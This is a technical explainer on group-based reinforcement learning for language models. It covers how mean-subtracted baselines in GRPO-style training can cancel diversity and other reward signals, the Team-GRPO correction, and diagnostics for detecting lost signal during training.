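To see where training ends up, Gao and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B choose among four options worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, plus a bonus for differing from the rest of the group. The policy that maximizes the group's average reward picks them 54%, 29%, 14% and 4% of the time. After training with Dr. GRPO, the model chose the best option 100% of the time with groups of two, 88% with groups of four and 80% with groups of eight. With the larger groups, it chose the second option nearly all the rest of the time. These results were within a percentage point of the formula's predictions.

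Other group-dependent rewards behave differently. If the trainer gives every response the score of the best one in the group, all the rewards are equal, so the advantages are zero at any group size. Rewarding each response for the share of other responses it beats is harmless on its own, because the group's total reward never changes. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) works out a case where a response earns a reward for agreeing with the majority. In groups of three with two possible answers, raw rewards, centred rewards and GRPO's advantages all give average updates in the same direction, so subtracting the mean does no damage there either. The externality in this case is the same for both answers, so $\alpha$ makes no difference.

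### Crediting what a response adds

Gao and colleagues' correction, Team-GRPO, asks how much the group's average reward would change if a response were missing. If $\bar r(\mathcal G)$ is the mean reward of the group and $\bar r(\mathcal G\setminus\{y_k\})$ is the mean after removing response $k$ and rescoring the rest, the advantage is

$$A_k=K\big[\bar r(\mathcal G)-\bar r(\mathcal G\setminus\{y_k\})\big]$$

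The rescored group doesn't contain response $k$, so the subtracted part is a legitimate baseline and the average update follows the true gradient.

Suppose three responses give the same answer, with a quality of 1, and a fourth gives a different answer, with a quality of 0.2. Each also earns a bonus equal to the share of the other responses that differ from it. The three matching responses each get $1+1/3=1.33$, and the fourth gets $0.2+1=1.2$. The mean is 1.3, so Dr. GRPO gives the fourth an advantage of −0.1 and makes it less likely. Without the fourth, the group would be three identical answers with a mean reward of 1, so Team-GRPO gives it an advantage of $4\times(1.3-1)=1.2$ and gives each of the others −0.4.

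The idea comes from multi-agent learning, where a *difference reward* gives each agent the team's result minus what the team would have achieved without that agent. With robots or game players, the second term is often hard to know, because the others might have acted differently. Here the other responses already exist, so the trainer only has to rescore them. If the bonus depends on pairwise distances, the trainer ignores the removed response's row and column in the distance table it has already computed. If a judge scores the set as a whole, rescoring takes $K$ extra judge calls, one for each response left out.

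In a group of two, removing one response leaves nothing to compare the other with. In that case, Team-GRPO uses the sum of the two rewards as the score and subtracts an estimate of that sum based on the other response and the rest of the batch.

The correction adds some noise. In exact calculations on a small problem, adjusted for step size, Team-GRPO had 5.3 times RLOO's variance with three responses, 1.7 times with four, 2.1 times with eight and 1.1 times with sixteen. The ratio is highest with three responses because the rescored group has only two members. RLOO's variance is lower partly because it cancels the signal that the designer added. More prompts per step would reduce Team-GRPO's noise but not RLOO's bias, which in the same calculations was 39% to 86% of the size of the true gradient.

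### Matching a population's answers

The clearest test used GlobalOpinionQA, which records how people in many countries answered survey questions. Gao and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country and trained it to reproduce that country's distribution of answers. The reward for a response was twice the share of people in the country who gave that answer, minus the share of responses in its group that gave the same answer. The second term keeps the policy from always choosing the most popular option.

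The table shows the squared distance from the real distribution on 510 unseen questions. It also shows where the formula predicts that training will settle on a question that divides people 60/40:

| Training | Responses per question | Predicted split | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.197 |
| Dr. GRPO | 2 | 100/0 | 0.491 |
| Dr. GRPO | 4 | 80/20 | 0.181 |
| Dr. GRPO | 8 | 73/27 | 0.179 |
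| Baseline from outside the group | 2 | 70/30 | 0.131 |
| Team-GRPO | 2 | 60/40 | 0.081 |
| Team-GRPO | 4 | 60/40 | 0.074 |
| Team-GRPO | 8 | 60/40 | 0.077 |

With two responses per question, Dr. GRPO made the model much worse than it was before training. On 97% of the test items, at least 90% of its answers were the same. Dividing by the standard deviation was no better, with an error of 0.508. The reward described the minority's preference correctly, but the baseline removed it during training. Pooling people's opinions into one score, by contrast, removes that preference before training starts.

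The third method, which simply takes the baseline from outside the group, had a lower error than Dr. GRPO at any group size, even though it gets only halfway to the correct value for the effect of the reward's second term. In exact calculations for six kinds of group-dependent reward, such a baseline always did at least as well as the group mean. Poly-EPO, which averages over subsets of a larger group, is unbiased like Team-GRPO. Its error was 0.078 with four responses and 0.074 with eight, but it can't run with two.

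### Open-ended answers

NoveltyBench, the second test, asks a model for ten answers to each open-ended prompt. It counts how many are distinct and computes a "utility" that adds up the quality of the new ones. Gao and colleagues trained on a DARLING-style reward, quality times one plus a multiple of the average distance from the other responses. The averages over three runs were:

| Training | Group size | Utility | Distinct answers out of 10 | Quality of the first answer |
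|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.01 | 4.33 | 7.58 |
| Dr. GRPO | 2 | 3.44 | 2.65 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO | 2 | 4.61 | 4.56 | 8.51 |
| Dr. GRPO | 8 | 4.12 | 3.51 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO | 8 | 4.68 | 4.55 | 8.70 |

When asked for a random prime number below 50, the model trained with Dr. GRPO in groups of two gave 23 in seven of ten answers, while the model trained with Team-GRPO named six different primes. Team-GRPO raised the number of distinct answers only from the original model's 4.33 to about 4.55, so most of its advantage in variety comes from preserving the variety the original model already had. Dr. GRPO was better for a user who reads a single answer. A second judge from a different developer also rated Team-GRPO's sets of answers higher but Dr. GRPO's first answers higher.

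### When a larger bonus is enough

If subtracting the mean shrinks the bonus to a third, the obvious fix is to triple it. This works when the bonus is symmetric, meaning that each pair of responses gives the same amount to both. The multiplier has to be

$$\frac{2(K-1)}{K-2}$$

which is 3 for groups of four and $7/3$ for groups of eight. With this multiplier, RLOO's advantages are identical to Team-GRPO's in every group. In the four-option test, tripling the bonus in groups of four brought Dr. GRPO's share for the best option down from 88% to 54%, as the formula predicts. The trainer must change the multiplier whenever the group size changes, and for groups of two no multiplier works because the surviving fraction is zero.

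DARLING-style rewards are asymmetric because a better response gets a larger bonus for the same distance. Suppose two responses are a distance of 1 apart and have qualities of 1 and 0.5, so their bonuses are $\lambda$ and $0.5\lambda$. This is the same as giving each response $0.75\lambda$ and then transferring $0.25\lambda$ from the worse one to the better one. The transfer doesn't change the group's total, so it doesn't affect the true gradient. RLOO and Dr. GRPO give the transfer more than full weight and shrink the shared part. Increasing $\lambda$ enlarges both, so in general no value of $\lambda$ gives the right balance.

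In groups of two, only the transfer remains, and raising the coefficient makes responses less varied. When Gao and colleagues raised it from 0.25 to 1 and then 2 on NoveltyBench, the average distance between Dr. GRPO's training responses fell from 0.193 to 0.186 and then 0.147. The problem is less severe in larger groups. In exact calculations with this type of reward, the best coefficient recovered on average 11% of Team-GRPO's group reward with two responses, 89% with four and 96% with eight, which may be close enough for someone who already trains with groups of eight.

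### An earlier argument about mode collapse

Before researchers had this formula, they suspected that the update rule contributed to mode collapse, the loss of variety that follows when a policy puts nearly all its probability on one response. Turner and Einhorn (2023) argued in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* that subtracting a value estimate lets one kind of event reinforce a behaviour without limit.

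In their example, a model completes "We had a…" with "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for 0.5. The value estimate is simply the last reward, and each advantage is added to the log-odds of the chosen word:

| Word sampled | Value estimate | Advantage | Probability of "wedding" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding | 0 | +1 | 73% |
| Party | 1 | −0.5 | 82% |
| Party | 0.5 | 0 | 82% |
| Wedding | 0.5 | +0.5 | 88% |

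Every "party" lowers the estimate, so the reward for the next "wedding" is above it again, and the probability of "wedding" approaches 100%. Turner and Einhorn proposed subtracting the predicted reward of the chosen word instead. The updates then stop once the predictions are right, when each word has gained log-odds equal to its reward, which leaves "wedding" at 62%. Two words with equal rewards would keep their initial odds, so this rule would also prevent drift.

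One commenter blamed the fluctuating estimate on its learning rate and denied that it causes mode collapse. The arithmetic supports this. If the baseline is the exact mean reward, the advantage of "wedding" is $0.5(1-p)$, where $p$ is its probability. This advantage stays positive until $p$ reaches 1, so the policy still converges to "wedding", because "wedding" maximizes the reward. Another commenter asked about choices such as saving a life or committing murder, where the designer wants the policy to settle completely on one option. Turner answered a similar objection by saying that rewards are a tool for shaping how a model makes decisions and needn't indicate what is best.

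A third comment connected the proposal to action-dependent control variates. Turner and Einhorn deliberately leave out the usual correction, which changes the objective and protects bad answers along with good ones. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and both answers equally likely at the start, the policy would keep giving the wrong answer 27% of the time unless the designer made the rewards larger.

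The experiments were inconclusive. On a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a tiny model trained with the new rule kept a mixed strategy, but the results varied between runs and the strategy may have been drifting towards random choice. An attempt to compare the methods on pretrained language models failed because the models couldn't learn the task. In a footnote, Turner wrote that later evidence had made him think training on human feedback was less responsible for mode collapse in language models than he had believed.

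## Measuring whether the signal survives

Subtracting the group mean can cancel a variety bonus. When this happens, the reward log still looks normal because the rewards are correct. To catch this kind of loss, a developer has to check the advantages as well as the rewards, first on a sample of responses and then throughout training.

### Counting ties before training

The developer samples a few hundred responses from the model, scores them, and lists pairs of responses that training should treat differently from each other, with the preferred response first. Applying the processing steps to each pair one by one shows which step removes the difference.

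Suppose a team is training a coding assistant. The grader measures the share of tests a program passes, and the trainer converts this to 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The trainer then adds 1 if the reply is within a length limit and subtracts the group mean.

| Preferred response | Other response | Raw scores | Pass or fail | Sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works, too long | Fails every test, short | Different | Different | Tied | Tied |
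| Passes 90% of tests, short | Fails every test, short | Different | Tied | Tied | Tied |
| Works, warns that a command deletes files, too long | Works, no warning, short | Wrong order | Wrong order | Wrong order | Wrong order |

The pass-or-fail step creates one tie, and the sum creates a second. Partial credit for tests would separate the nearly working program from the failing one, and a larger weight on correctness would separate the long working program from the short failing one. The third pair never ties, but its order is wrong from the start because no reward covers the warning and writing it makes the reply too long. The developer should record the order of each pair as well as the ties.

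The check requires whole groups of sampled responses, because a pair's advantages can depend on the other responses in the group. Under decoupled normalization, for example, the advantages can rank the same two responses correctly in one group and incorrectly in another. A useful record for each pair is the shares of groups in which its advantages are correctly ordered, tied or reversed.

### The collapse ratio

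Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LightningRL*, count ties automatically, without a list of pairs. Their *collapse ratio* is the share of pairs within a group whose advantages differ by less than a small threshold $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{collapse ratio}=\frac{\text{number of pairs with }|\hat A_i-\hat A_j|<\varepsilon}{\text{number of pairs in the same group}}$$

In the section on combining rewards, GRPO gave four responses advantages of 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73. Three of the six pairs of responses are tied, so the ratio of tied pairs to all pairs is 0.5. Decoupled normalization leaves only the two identical responses tied, which lowers the ratio to 0.17.

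*LightningRL* trains diffusion language models, which can write several tokens at once, with one reward for correctness and another for speed. It reports these ratios:

| Group size | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse ratio | 0.0137 | 0.0111 | 0.0114 | 0.0122 | 0.0144 |

Little more than 1% of pairs were tied at any group size. Hu and colleagues also report that removing decoupled normalization raised the ratio and lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 90.3% to 85.3%.

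Ties are rare in their setup because the speed reward takes many different values and the training program discards groups in which all responses are about equally fast, so their ratios are not a target for other setups. With a single right-or-wrong reward, a group of eight always has a ratio of at least 0.43, because correct responses tie with each other and so do wrong ones, but these ties are harmless. The ratio also does not reflect order, so the missing file warning would not raise it. It works best for comparing two ways of processing the same scores.

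### What to log during training

| Log | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| The average of each reward | One falls while the total rises |
| The share of groups that are all right, and the share that are all wrong | The all-wrong share grows |
| The correlation of each reward with the final advantage | It is near zero or negative for a quality the designer wants |
| The gradient's signal-to-noise ratio | It is near zero while the policy still has much to learn |

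The separate averages can show a collapse that appears late in the total, or not at all. When Hu and colleagues trained with the older method TraceRL on the same two rewards, the accuracy reward dropped sharply while speed improved only a little.

Unanimous groups, in which the responses are all correct or all wrong, become more common as a policy improves, so a rise in their total share is ambiguous. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* instead tracks the share of prompts with at least one correct response, which falls only when more groups are all wrong.

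For the correlations, the developer subtracts each group's mean from the reward and compares the result with the advantage the program actually uses. This also works for methods that the formula for summed rewards doesn't cover. With about 1,000 responses, the standard error is roughly 0.03, so a single batch is usually enough to detect a correlation of −0.1. Alarm thresholds have to come from runs of the same kind, as they did for the early-warning rule for agents with a prediction bonus.

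### Estimating the signal-to-noise ratio

Gradient size is a poor measure of signal because noise also makes gradients large. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui et al., 2026) sorted prompts by reward spread and found that prompts with almost no spread still produced substantial gradients with hardly any useful signal.

Splitting each batch in two separates signal from noise. The program divides the prompts at random, keeps each group whole because its responses share a baseline, and computes the average gradient of each half, $g_1$ and $g_2$. It then estimates

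$$\text{signal}=g_1\cdot g_2,\qquad \text{noise}=\tfrac14\,\|g_1-g_2\|^2$$

The noise in the two halves is independent, so it averages out of the product, which leaves the squared length of the average update. The other term estimates the gradient variance of the full batch. The two terms add up to the squared length of the full batch's gradient.

Suppose the model has two parameters and the halves give gradients $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$. The signal is $3+3=6$ and the noise is $(4+4)/4=2$, so the signal-to-noise ratio is $\sqrt{6/2}\approx1.7$. If the halves instead give $(3,1)$ and $(-1,3)$, the signal is $-3+3=0$ and the noise is $(16+4)/4=5$. The full gradient in the second case contains no measurable signal, even though its squared length is 5, only modestly smaller than the 8 in the first case.

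A single split is unreliable and can even give a negative product. The developer should average the signal and the noise separately over many batches from the same stage of training before dividing. Such comparisons can need a lot of data. *GradAlign* (2026) measured the similarity between gradients twice, with new samples each time, and the correlation between the two sets of results rose from 0.30 with 32 responses per problem to 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512.

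*Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) uses a simpler formula that overstates the signal. It samples eight responses to a prompt and divides the squared length of their mean gradient by the variance between the gradients. Eight independent gradients of pure noise would still give a ratio of about 1/8, because their mean is never exactly zero.

The split adds little computation, but the program has to keep a copy of one half's gradient. When a model is spread over many machines, *GAC* (2026) describes how each machine can multiply its own parts of the two gradients and share only the resulting numbers. The measurement should use the gradients before the optimizer rescales them.

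### From noise to direction

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, connect noise to the direction of the update. They measure direction with the cosine, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a batch of $B$ responses, the expected cosine between the estimated and the true gradient is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

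Here $c$ is the cosine between the average update and the true gradient, and $\nu/B$ is the noise divided by the signal. In the first numerical example, $\nu/B$ is 1/3, so the expected cosine is $0.87c$. Wei and colleagues tested the formula on a simulated running robot, using about two million attempts to estimate the true gradient. The formula's median error was 0.003.

Larger batches shrink $\nu/B$ but leave $c$ unchanged. A high signal-to-noise ratio therefore means that another batch would give a similar update, but the update could still point in the wrong direction. Measuring that error requires scores the developer trusts. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares gradients from a model's labels with gradients from human labels on the same inputs. A developer can do the same by having people rescore a few hundred responses and computing the gradient with each set of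 scores.

### A log with a disappearing behaviour

Suppose the team notices that the coding assistant gets no credit for warning users about deleted files, and adds a reward of 0.5 for a warning. A working program and a short reply still earn 1 each. Warnings always push the reply over the length limit, and nothing else does.

The table follows a policy with two parameters, the log-odds of a working program and the log-odds of a warning. Training uses exact gradients with a step size of 0.1. The variance is for one sampled response, with the mean reward as the baseline:

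| Step | Total reward | Gradient variance | Programs that work | Replies with a warning | Correlation of warning reward with advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.65 | 0.108 | 80% | 30% | −0.50 |
| 50 | 1.78 | 0.096 | 88% | 21% | −0.54 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 0.079 | 92% | 16% | −0.56 |
| 200 | 1.90 | 0.056 | 95% | 10% | −0.58 |
| 1,000 | 1.98 | 0.015 | 99% | 2% | −0.58 |

The total reward rises, the gradient variance falls, and the warnings nearly disappear. The correlation shows the problem at step 0, before the policy has changed. The average warning reward shows it later and less clearly, since it drops only from 0.15 to 0.105 points by step 50. Repeating the pair check after adding the reward would have revealed the mistake before training, because a working program with a warning earns 1.5 and one without earns 2.

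The signal-to-noise ratio doesn't reveal the problem. At step 0 it is 0.58 for one response and about 19 for a batch of 1,024. The batch update is almost free of noise, but it reliably removes the warnings because responses without them get higher rewards.

### Comparing two estimators fairly

To compare only the noise, the developer should apply both estimators to the same saved policy, as Wei and colleagues did. Comparing what the policies learn requires full training runs, which need more care.

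Because rescaling the advantages can change the effective step size, each method should get its own search over the same range of step sizes. *Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) compared a new method with GRPO at three step sizes and found gains of 7.2, 7.6 and 8.0 points in final accuracy, so a lucky choice of step size probably doesn't explain the improvement. But GRPO had only 16 responses per update, and the gain may be smaller at more typical batch sizes.

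The best step size also changes with the batch size. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that doubling the batch size without changing the step size meant training needed 67% more responses to reach the same target. When they also increased the step size by a factor of $\sqrt2$, progress per response stayed about the same.

Both methods should have the same sampling budget, which an equal number of updates doesn't guarantee. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) compares methods that sample one response per prompt with methods that sample several, once with equal numbers of prompts and once with equal numbers of responses. Discarded responses should count toward the budget. Li and colleagues count only the responses they keep, which is reasonable for comparing batch sizes but would leave out most of the extra computation that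 a filter such as DAPO's requires.

Which method performs better can also depend on the number of responses per update, so a result at one batch size may not hold at another. In Wei and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 2.7 points with 4 responses per update and by 1.9 with 16, but no version of PPO beat GRPO with 1,024 or 4,096.

Training runs that differ only in their random seed can differ in score by as much as the effect under study. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write programs, using three seeds per setting. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and at most about 0.5 for a 32-billion-parameter one. With a standard deviation of 1 point and three runs per method, the standard error of the difference between two methods' average scores is about 0.8 points, so a gain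 of 1 point is weak evidence that one method is better.

Wei and colleagues say that a method leads only if the difference exceeds twice its standard error. That rule is still lenient with three runs per method, because two identical methods will differ by that much about 12% of the time if the variation is roughly normal.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) recommends rerunning the same recipe with new seeds before comparing recipes. In that project, the variation between runs was about twice the sampling error that papers usually report, and more test scores from one run cannot replace more runs. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) averages the last five evaluations of each run, which reduces the effect of lucky checkpoints, but counts each run only once when computing uncertainty.

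This is an old problem in reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2021 reanalysis of Atari results in which several well-known improvements vanished or reversed once the researchers accounted for variation between runs.

The final test should use a measure that was not a training reward, and the developer should choose the checkpoint using data that is not in that test. Wei and colleagues selected checkpoints on 500 held-out problems and then tested them on five other mathematics benchmarks. For the coding assistant, people could read its replies to new requests that involve deleting files and judge whether a user would understand the risk.

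### Behaviours that no reward scores

If the team had never added a reward for warnings, they would have had no average or correlation to log, and only the list of pairs could have shown that information was lost. The signal-to-noise ratio can't show this either, because it measures how consistently training follows the existing reward.

*RAGEN-2* describes a failure of this kind, called template collapse. An agent's reasoning still varies between responses to the same prompt but stops depending on the prompt's content. The reward may stay stable because generic reasoning sometimes succeeds, and entropy, the usual measure of variety, can stay high.

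Wang and colleagues detect template collapse by computing how probable each piece of reasoning is under every prompt in the batch. Reasoning that depends on its prompt should usually be most probable under that prompt. With 64 prompts, this method would pick the right prompt for fully generic reasoning 1.6% of the time, by chance. A related score had a rank correlation of 0.39 with final performance, while the correlations for entropy were between −0.11 and −0.14.

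Somebody wrote that test because they already knew about the failure. To look for others, a developer can read responses from the original and current models to the same prompts side by side. A behaviour that appears in 2% of responses will be absent from a random sample of 50 more than a third of the time, so the prompts should include situations that call for rare behaviours, such as requests to delete files.
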